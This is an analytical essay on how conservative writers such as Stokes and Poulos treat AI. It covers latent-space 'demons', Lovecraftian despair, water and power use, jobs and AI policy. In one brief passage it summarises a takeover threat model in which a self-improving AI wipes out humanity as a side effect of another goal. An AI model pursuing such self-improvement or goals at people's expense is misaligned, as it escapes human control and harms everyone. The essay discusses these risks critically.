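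The comparison suits supervised fine-tuning fairly well, because somebody chooses the examples and the choice affects many people who had no say in it. It suits human feedback less well, because people who rate a model's answers are more like teachers marking essays than bishops choosing books. A canon is also public, so a Protestant can look up which books a Catholic Bible contains and argue about them, but a chatbot's users can't normally inspect the ratings behind it.

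Open weights change the dispute because anyone with the files and enough computing power can fine-tune a model again. Christians have lived with more than one canon for centuries, and the owners of open models could do the same. Poulos hopes communities will do much the same when they "catechize the bots".

### "Demonic" regions

In the same essay, Stokes claims that users can wander into parts of a model's latent space that are, "in a meaningful sense, demonic". A model represents each piece of text or image as a long list of numbers, and things with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. Latent space is the set of all possible lists, which engineers often picture as a landscape.

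He gives two explanations. The first is disorder. A model's weights start out as chaos, and training uses a great deal of electricity to put them in order. Early image generators drew melting faces and hands with too many fingers where training had not gone far enough. The second is the training data, which includes some of the worst things people have ever written.

The picture of a landscape is useful because a model's next answer depends on the conversation so far. A long and strange exchange can lead to replies that an ordinary question would almost never produce. As Stokes says, developers can make such replies hard to reach without getting rid of them.

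The analogy fails where he conflates disorder with evil. A badly trained model produces gibberish or a hand with seven fingers, which is unpleasant but does little harm. To talk someone into suicide, a model needs grammar, tact and a steady purpose, which it gets from successful training. Most of the malice must therefore come from the data, and a better-ordered model could be more dangerous. Stokes is close to Augustine's view that evil is a good thing spoiled, since he describes the ugly pictures as something normal that the model has "twisted". But Augustine was thinking of a will that turns away from God, and random numbers have no will. Stokes's account doesn't require spirits. He believes in supernatural evil, but he compares talk of summoning a demon through superintelligence to boys telling ghost stories round a campfire.

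### Lovecraft and despair

Stokes's own ghost story came earlier. One October, as a break from writing about AI, he started reading H. P. Lovecraft (d. 1937), in whose horror stories people stumble on ancient, immensely powerful beings that care nothing for them. He stopped after six and a half stories because they left him so depressed.

Stokes's essay on this first appeared in 2023, when RealClearBooks reproduced its opening as *H. P. Lovecraft, Prophet Of AGI*. Return very probably published it first, because Stokes calls another contributor a "fellow RETURN writer". Blaze Media's later version, *HP Lovecraft, prophet of AI doom*, has small changes of wording and references to 2024, so some of the argument may date from the revision. It still begins with "This past Halloween", although that Halloween must have been in 2022.

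A few of the parallels are playful. Stokes compares the sleeping monster in "The Call of Cthulhu", which shapes the dreams of people all over the world, to the algorithms that put the same images into everyone's feed. The serious parallel comes from the story's first paragraph, where the narrator fears that the sciences will one day piece together their scattered knowledge and reveal a reality that people can't bear. Lovecraft thought the human mind was too small to do this, and Stokes asks what would happen if a machine could.

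Such a machine might argue convincingly that everything that makes life worth living is a comforting delusion, and its achievements would seem to support the argument. If it lengthened lives or made space travel possible without any use for love or for good and evil, people might decide that love and morality were like the icons on a computer screen, a convenience for users who can't read the code underneath. Stokes worries about the catastrophe of "an AGI [artificial general intelligence] that makes us not want to live anymore".

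That would be a bad inference. Curing ageing would show that a machine is good at cell biology. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra had made advances on ten major open problems in mathematics by August 2026, and none of them bears on whether parents are right to love their children. Stokes is predicting that other people will make the inference, without endorsing it. People often do trust experts on matters outside their field.

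Stokes's guess about who would despair first is shakier. He suspects it would be people who think they have accepted a random universe. As a Christian, he has already resolved to disbelieve any account of the universe that has no place for love. But Lovecraft himself is a counterexample. He wrote in 1927 that human interests have no significance in the cosmos, and he went on writing stories for years. A person who already believes this may be less distressed to hear it from a machine. Stokes's resolution would protect him from despair whether or not the machine was right, so it isn't evidence that the machine is wrong. He admits that he isn't certain of anything and that he dreads finding out.

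The extinction argument doesn't depend on what people believe. In Stokes's summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an AI improves itself until it is as far beyond people as they are beyond insects. It then wipes them out, probably as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The despair scenario depends on people being persuaded, but it doesn't require the machine to have weapons, factories, or a goal that conflicts with human survival.

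The two dangers can coexist. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, warned against treating fears about AI as competing scenarios, because several could come true at once. These two could also reinforce each other. A demoralised population would be slower to switch off a dangerous machine, and constant talk of extinction might persuade some people that nothing is worth doing.

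Stokes calls despair the "primary risk" but doesn't claim that extinction is impossible. He later called himself agnostic about superintelligence in a September 2025 newsletter post, and in *Silicon Rebellion* he says he doesn't particularly believe in it. This doubt weakens his own argument almost as much as it weakens Yudkowsky's, because the machine in the Lovecraft essay also works miracles.

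A smaller version of the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *Silicon Rebellion*, Stokes mentions that models can produce text that reinforces "tendencies toward depression or grandiose psychosis", and present-day chatbots can already do this. This complicates his case for decentralised AI. A company can correct its chatbot if it encourages a depressed user to give up, but it can't correct a model stored on that user's laptop. But a fault in one company's chatbot can affect hundreds of millions of people, whereas households with different models wouldn't all get the same bad advice. The company's chatbot is probably safer for the depressed user, while having many different models would better protect against the general loss of heart that Stokes fears most.

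## Between techno-optimists and conservative opponents of AI

Stokes distrusts the large AI companies, as do many conservatives who want the government to restrain them. But he wants more people to have AI of their own, while most of these conservatives want less AI. Return's writers have had to argue both with these conservatives and with the investors who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

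### What the two sides want

Americans who follow AI policy often call the two sides accelerationists and doomers. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier writes that accelerationists want companies to release even very capable models quickly, so that the benefits spread, while doomers want extensive testing first. This distinction works for arguments about release dates, but Return focuses more on what AI is for.

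Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the optimists' case in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He argued that technology is the main source of lasting growth and that free markets direct it best. He also argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". Supporters of e/acc go further and see the growth of intelligence and energy use as a tendency of the universe that people ought to help along. Neither view rules out all regulation. Andreessen's firm, a16z, accepts in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that states should regulate harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination, but it worries more about the burden of state laws on start-ups and open-source developers.

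Conservative opponents think AI threatens things that growth can't replace, such as self-government, work and the belief that God made human beings in his image. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump who hosts the podcast *War Room*, wants the government to decide which models companies may release. In May 2026, he and more than 60 other "America First" leaders, including over 30 pastors, asked the White House to require vetting of the most powerful systems (Maginnis, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the National Conservatism Conference in 2025 that Americanism and the "transhumanist revolution" could not coexist. The same month, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems for federal evaluation before release.

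Rachel Bovard, of the Conservative Partnership Institute in Washington, uses language as fierce as theirs. At the same conference, she said that transhumanism came "straight from the pathetic boardrooms of hell". But she also told conservatives not to "cower in a Luddite crouch", and she supports AI in research, medicine and transport. She accepts AI as a tool that helps people do what they naturally do, but not as a substitute for human knowledge, relationships or craft.

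Bovard's distinction between tools and substitutes is attractive, but how it applies depends on whose work one considers. A program that writes routine code is a tool for the senior engineer who directs it, but it replaces the junior engineer whom the company no longer hires. The distinction works better for relationships, because a chatbot that poses as a girlfriend replaces a person from anyone's point of view.

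Poulos and Askonas had looked for a position outside both camps in July 2023, in a conversation on Blaze's streaming channel rather than in Return. Blaze Media said their approach "neither entirely rejects nor submits to technology". Askonas called AI a part of creation and said people should use it for its good purposes, although others would use it for evil ones. He advised viewers to pray, pay attention to the world around them, and choose their technology deliberately, which is sensible advice for a household but doesn't help a legislator decide whether to require testing.

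Poulos made a similar argument in a 2025 Return article, *The awesome AI future JD Vance just announced depends on one thing*. He agreed with doomers that "mandatory love" for AI would lead to servitude, but not that "compulsory hate" was the only alternative. His example of hatred was a prominent doomer's demand for airstrikes on data centres, which is an easy position to argue against. But Bovard doesn't hate AI, and even Bannon's letter asked for tests and permits, which governments also require for medicines and aircraft.

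### The politics of "Silicon Rebellion"

Stokes interviewed both Bannon and Bovard for his *Frontier* essay *Silicon Rebellion*. He divides the conflict over AI into two "theaters". The material one concerns water, electricity and jobs. The spiritual one concerns whether superintelligence would be a god or a destroyer, whether chatbots corrupt their users, and whose moral values the models should have. Stokes thinks one question connects all these disputes: whether a few people or many will hold the power that AI brings.

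Bannon told him, "We are summoning the demon." Bannon took this line, his best known on AI, from one of the billionaires he is fighting. Elon Musk used almost the same words in 2014, according to Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025). Bannon gives them a theological meaning, saying that the Holy Spirit makes people resemble God and that men are now trying to do that work themselves. He also thinks nobody will be able to reverse it.

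Stokes suspects that the populists' real aims are spiritual, and that both right and left bring up water and electricity mainly to weaken the billionaires. He offers little evidence about their motives. He admits that voters who worry about their bills and jobs are sincere, so the figures matter whatever Bannon's reasons are.

Stokes's disagreement with Bannon about remedies is more important. Both men object to a few executives controlling AI, but Bannon would give the power to the federal government, while Stokes would spread it among people running their own models. Compulsory government approval could easily work against Stokes's aim, because a large company can afford a long review and a volunteer who modifies an open model probably can't. Stokes accuses Google, Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting such rules for this reason. But decentralisation doesn't answer Bannon's complaint that nobody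 asked the public, since people who don't want AI would still have to live among those who do.

Bannon also predicted that AI would become a central issue in the 2026 midterm elections, and he was at least partly right. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, Jarvis (2026) endorsed Politico's description of an alliance of "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" that opposed AI companies and their data centres.

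Republicans remained divided over AI. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports on a September debate between Joe Allen, formerly "transhumanism editor" of *War Room*, and the investor Joe Lonsdale before a hard-right audience. Lonsdale placed AI in an American tradition that included the railways and the Boeing 747. Allen replied that billionaires were making the decisions and that people like him "were not consulted". Smith thought Allen dominated, although Allen's solution was more government, which conservatives traditionally oppose.

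### Water and electricity

Stokes calls the alarm about water "essentially fake". He gives two figures for American data centres, about 0.2% and about 0.04% of the country's freshwater consumption, without explaining the difference. The smaller figure counts "direct" consumption, the water that evaporates on site while cooling the machines. The larger one, 200 to 250 million gallons a day, almost certainly adds the water that power stations use to generate the data centres' electricity. Stokes introduces the larger figure just after explaining evaporative cooling, so readers will probably think that all of that water evaporates on site.

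The difference matters for his comparison with golf. He writes that golf courses consume about 30 times as much water as all data centres combined. By his figures, data centres directly consume 40 to 50 million gallons a day, and 30 times that is 1.2 to 1.5 billion gallons. The golf industry's own surveys give a total of about 1.5 billion. The comparison therefore works only with the 0.04% figure. With the 0.2% figure, golf uses about six times as much water as data centres.

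Golf still uses more water on either count, and Stokes is right that data centres use little nationally. He is less convincing when he says this is unlikely to change even if companies build everything they have planned. He cites a Deloitte estimate that AI data centres' demand for power could grow thirtyfold between 2024 and 2035. If AI accounts for a fifth of the larger water figure, and its water use grows as fast as its power use, its water use would reach about 1.2% of today's freshwater consumption. This estimate is crude because engineers can change how they cool machines and generate power. The share would still be modest, but a town that shares an aquifer with a new data centre can run short of water long before the country does.

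United Nations University's *Rising emissions, depleting water and vanishing land* (2026) projects that by 2030 the world's data centres will have a water footprint equal to the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people. This can be reconciled with Stokes's figures because basic domestic needs are a small part of the water people use, and farming takes far more.

Stokes takes electricity more seriously. American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, over 4% of the country's consumption. He estimates that AI accounted for about a fifth of this, which would be roughly 37 TWh, or 0.8% of the national total. He also cites a Deloitte figure that supports this estimate. Deloitte put AI data centres' demand at 4 gigawatts in 2024, which comes to about 35 TWh over a full year.

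He then argues that AI can't explain rising household electricity bills, since the average monthly bill rose from $114 in 2014 to $142 in 2024 and most of that decade came before ChatGPT. The timing supports him, but consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the average bill fell after inflation and there was no national surge to explain. National averages also hide places where data centres cluster. The Electric Power Research Institute estimated that data centres used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023.

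The forecasts are more worrying than the record. Deloitte projects 123 gigawatts for 2035, which, if drawn all year, would equal about a quarter of the electricity the country used in 2024. Stokes wants to build more grid capacity, and he expects more efficient chips to increase consumption by making AI cheaper. He also tells critics that they can't call AI both a bubble that nobody wants and a threat to the power supply. Critics can still call it both a bubble and a threat if they drop the claim that nobody wants it, since investors can lose money on a product that people use heavily because it is cheap. Stokes himself writes of data centres that companies may build "before the investment bubble pops".

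### Jobs and superintelligence

Stokes thinks jobs are a more urgent problem than electricity, but he distrusts the executives who forecast job losses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Stokes points out that Amodei is also telling investors that Anthropic could sell to the entire labour market. He makes a similar charge against OpenAI's Sam Altman, claiming without a source that Altman stands to earn billions when the company declares it has reached artificial general intelligence.

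Stokes doubts that AI will replace every worker within five years, though he expects it to take many junior jobs. That hardly contradicts Amodei, whose forecast covered only half of entry-level office jobs. Stokes's experience even supports the forecast, since his company hires no software developers below principal engineer because AI tools do the work of "entire teams of junior coders". If most companies did the same, much of Amodei's forecast would come true without any better models.

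In January 2026 Amodei suggested that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. He described engineers at Anthropic who let the model write code and then edited it. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, while people still directed and reviewed the work. Amodei was closer than Stokes on how much work AI would do, but Stokes was right that it would still need experienced supervisors.

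Both men's employment forecasts run until about 2030, so it is too early to judge either. Unemployment figures may also be slow to show the damage. A company that stops recruiting graduates doesn't dismiss anyone, so the first sign would be a shortage of junior vacancies. Stokes also warns that when today's senior engineers retire, nobody will have trained their successors.

His doubts about superintelligence have held up less well. Many people in Trump's circle shared them. In August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, so no godlike system was pulling ahead. But competing models can have similar scores even as they all improve faster. Stokes had a different reason for his doubts. He thought AI researchers judged progress poorly because they focused too much on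 benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare their models.

That objection is much weaker now that AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems, which nobody designed as tests for them. There is also some evidence of the self-improvement that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. METR attributed this mostly to AI doing more of the work.

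By the end of 2026, Stokes's comparison with campfire ghost stories was too dismissive. Still, faster progress doesn't prove that machines will keep improving until they surpass people at everything. Researchers could run short of computing power, or the remaining problems could be much harder.

### Poulos on what people blame on AI

Poulos defended AI from the populists in a Blaze Media column published on 16 June 2026. He begins by claiming that most of the damage people attribute to AI happened before capable AI was part of everyday life. In his account, smartphones and social media became ubiquitous around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. Governments avoided a collapse by improvising, but corruption and debt kept weakening the country. The COVID lockdowns, he says, then brought closed churches, runaway inflation, exhausted savings and a cost of living that put middle-class life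 out of reach.

He says people blame AI anyway because they can't fight their own downward mobility but feel they can fight the "clankers" (slang for robots) and the people who make them, so AI has become "the perfect scapegoat". He concludes that "killing AI will not regrow our spiritual and social roots". He adds that the country needs a financial reboot and a new system of government, and is in such poor condition that it may have to rely more on machines than it otherwise would. He also rejects the opposite error of treating AI as a saviour, and hopes this will leave room for an approach most people can accept.

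The dates support his first claim. Churches closed in 2020 and inflation rose sharply in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. His explanation of the backlash is plausible but untested. If he is right, people who lost the most in 2008 and during the pandemic should be the most hostile to AI, even when their own jobs are safe. A survey could check this, but he doesn't cite one.

AI can still add to harm that had earlier causes. Lockdowns can't explain why a company stops hiring junior programmers in 2026 or how a model breaks into a hospital's computers. And if Americans have lost the savings and institutions that would have helped them adapt, AI can hurt them more than it would have hurt a healthier country. In injury law, a defendant who strikes someone with an unusually thin skull is liable for the whole injury. Poulos describes the country's vulnerability very well, but he treats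 it mostly as a reason to blame AI less.

Stokes handles the same issue better in *Silicon Rebellion*. He attributes most past technology layoffs to overhiring when interest rates were near zero, but expects AI to cause job losses later.

People can have good reason to prevent new harm from AI even though ending it wouldn't restore anyone's savings. Poulos gives the least support to the claim that needs it most, that the country must rely more on machines. He doesn't say which machines would carry out a financial reboot, who would own them, or why they wouldn't strengthen the governing system he wants to dismantle. He also says that social recovery must come by "the slow way", which fits badly with relying more on technology that people already feel was forced on them.

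The column also changes the diagnosis he gave in 2021. The Federalist's *In ‘Human Forever,’ James Poulos Declares War On The Digital Age* (2021) described a book about a "digital catastrophe" that had turned everyone with a phone into a cyborg. In 2026 his "comprehensive catastrophe" consists of inflation, closures and lost savings, and he reports without much protest that most Americans find smartphones manageable. He now attributes most of the damage to national confidence to bad government and bad money, rather than to digital technology as he did in the book. He could reconcile the two views by arguing that digital media made the government worse, but he doesn't in the column.

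Some of Poulos's outlook has stayed the same. In 2021 the reviewer at The Worthy House already placed him on a narrow path "between false utopia and catastrophe", a position close to treating AI as neither saviour nor scapegoat. He still believes that machine memory has overtaken human imagination. But he now spends more effort calming people who fear technology than warning those who trust it.

### Return and Poulos on AI law

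Return's coverage of AI law became more cautious as the Trump administration did. In the summer of 2025 it ran Blaze Media's *Trump’s AI plan prioritizes innovation over regulation*, which opened by declaring the "obsession with 'AI safety'" over. Vice President JD Vance had similarly dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalled. By 2026 Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at hacking, and on 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI.

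Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes the order's central measure as a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to models before release. Zach Laidlaw covered the order in Blaze Media's *After fierce debate, Trump opts for federal controls in AI development*, which appeared at Return's address on Blaze's website. He noted that the government gained no power to block a release. He placed himself "somewhere in the middle". He wanted the state to stop companies from harming people, but feared that a future left-wing government would use the precedent to censor models.

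Poulos was more hostile. *Ain’t no scam* (Poulos, 2026) describes security agencies "gatekeeping" new models while companies waited "blind" for decisions, which makes a voluntary review sound like a mandatory licence. Poulos also denied that the order had strong support among conservatives or Trump's own movement. He may be right about this order, but Bannon and his allies had asked for something stricter two weeks earlier. The headline offers Bitcoin as the remedy, as his book did for many other problems.

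Stephen Pimentel, an engineer and essayist, made a better case against the order in Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026). He acknowledged that companies could choose whether to take part and that the danger from hacking was real, but he objected to the order's secrecy. The Treasury and the National Security Agency would set classified tests to decide which models the order covered, then help choose the "trusted partners" who received them first. Outsiders couldn't check whether the agencies had judged well or favoured a friend. A reader who wanted compulsory testing could accept this criticism and ask for public standards.

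On the law, Poulos is closer to Andreessen than to Bannon, although his religious language is closer to Bannon's. Blaze as a whole has no settled position. Its opinion pages have carried both a defence of state AI laws, *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act hides a big ugly AI betrayal*, and a call for a moratorium on them, *AI faces death by a thousand state regulations*. In November 2026 they also ran Charles Wilcox's *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, which accused Anthropic of spreading fear to rig the industry's rules, much as Stokes had accused Big Tech in 2023.

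Poulos's later columns are mostly about the people who warn about AI. *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (Poulos, September 2026) summed up the doomers' creed as "let's create an evil god so we can save the world from it". A year and a half earlier, he had described doomers in Return as wanting to destroy data centres, but now he described them as building the machines. He welcomed signs that the White House and its allies were returning to a basic rule against hellish acts, though someone must still decide which acts the rule forbids.

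In a 1 November reply to Bill Gates, Poulos argued that a self-fulfilling prophecy needs willing participants, so an audience can defeat it by refusing to believe it. This is a good reply to prophecies that work through belief, such as a financial panic or the despair that Stokes fears. It doesn't help against a model that can break into a power company's network, because the attack would work whether or not anyone believed the warning.
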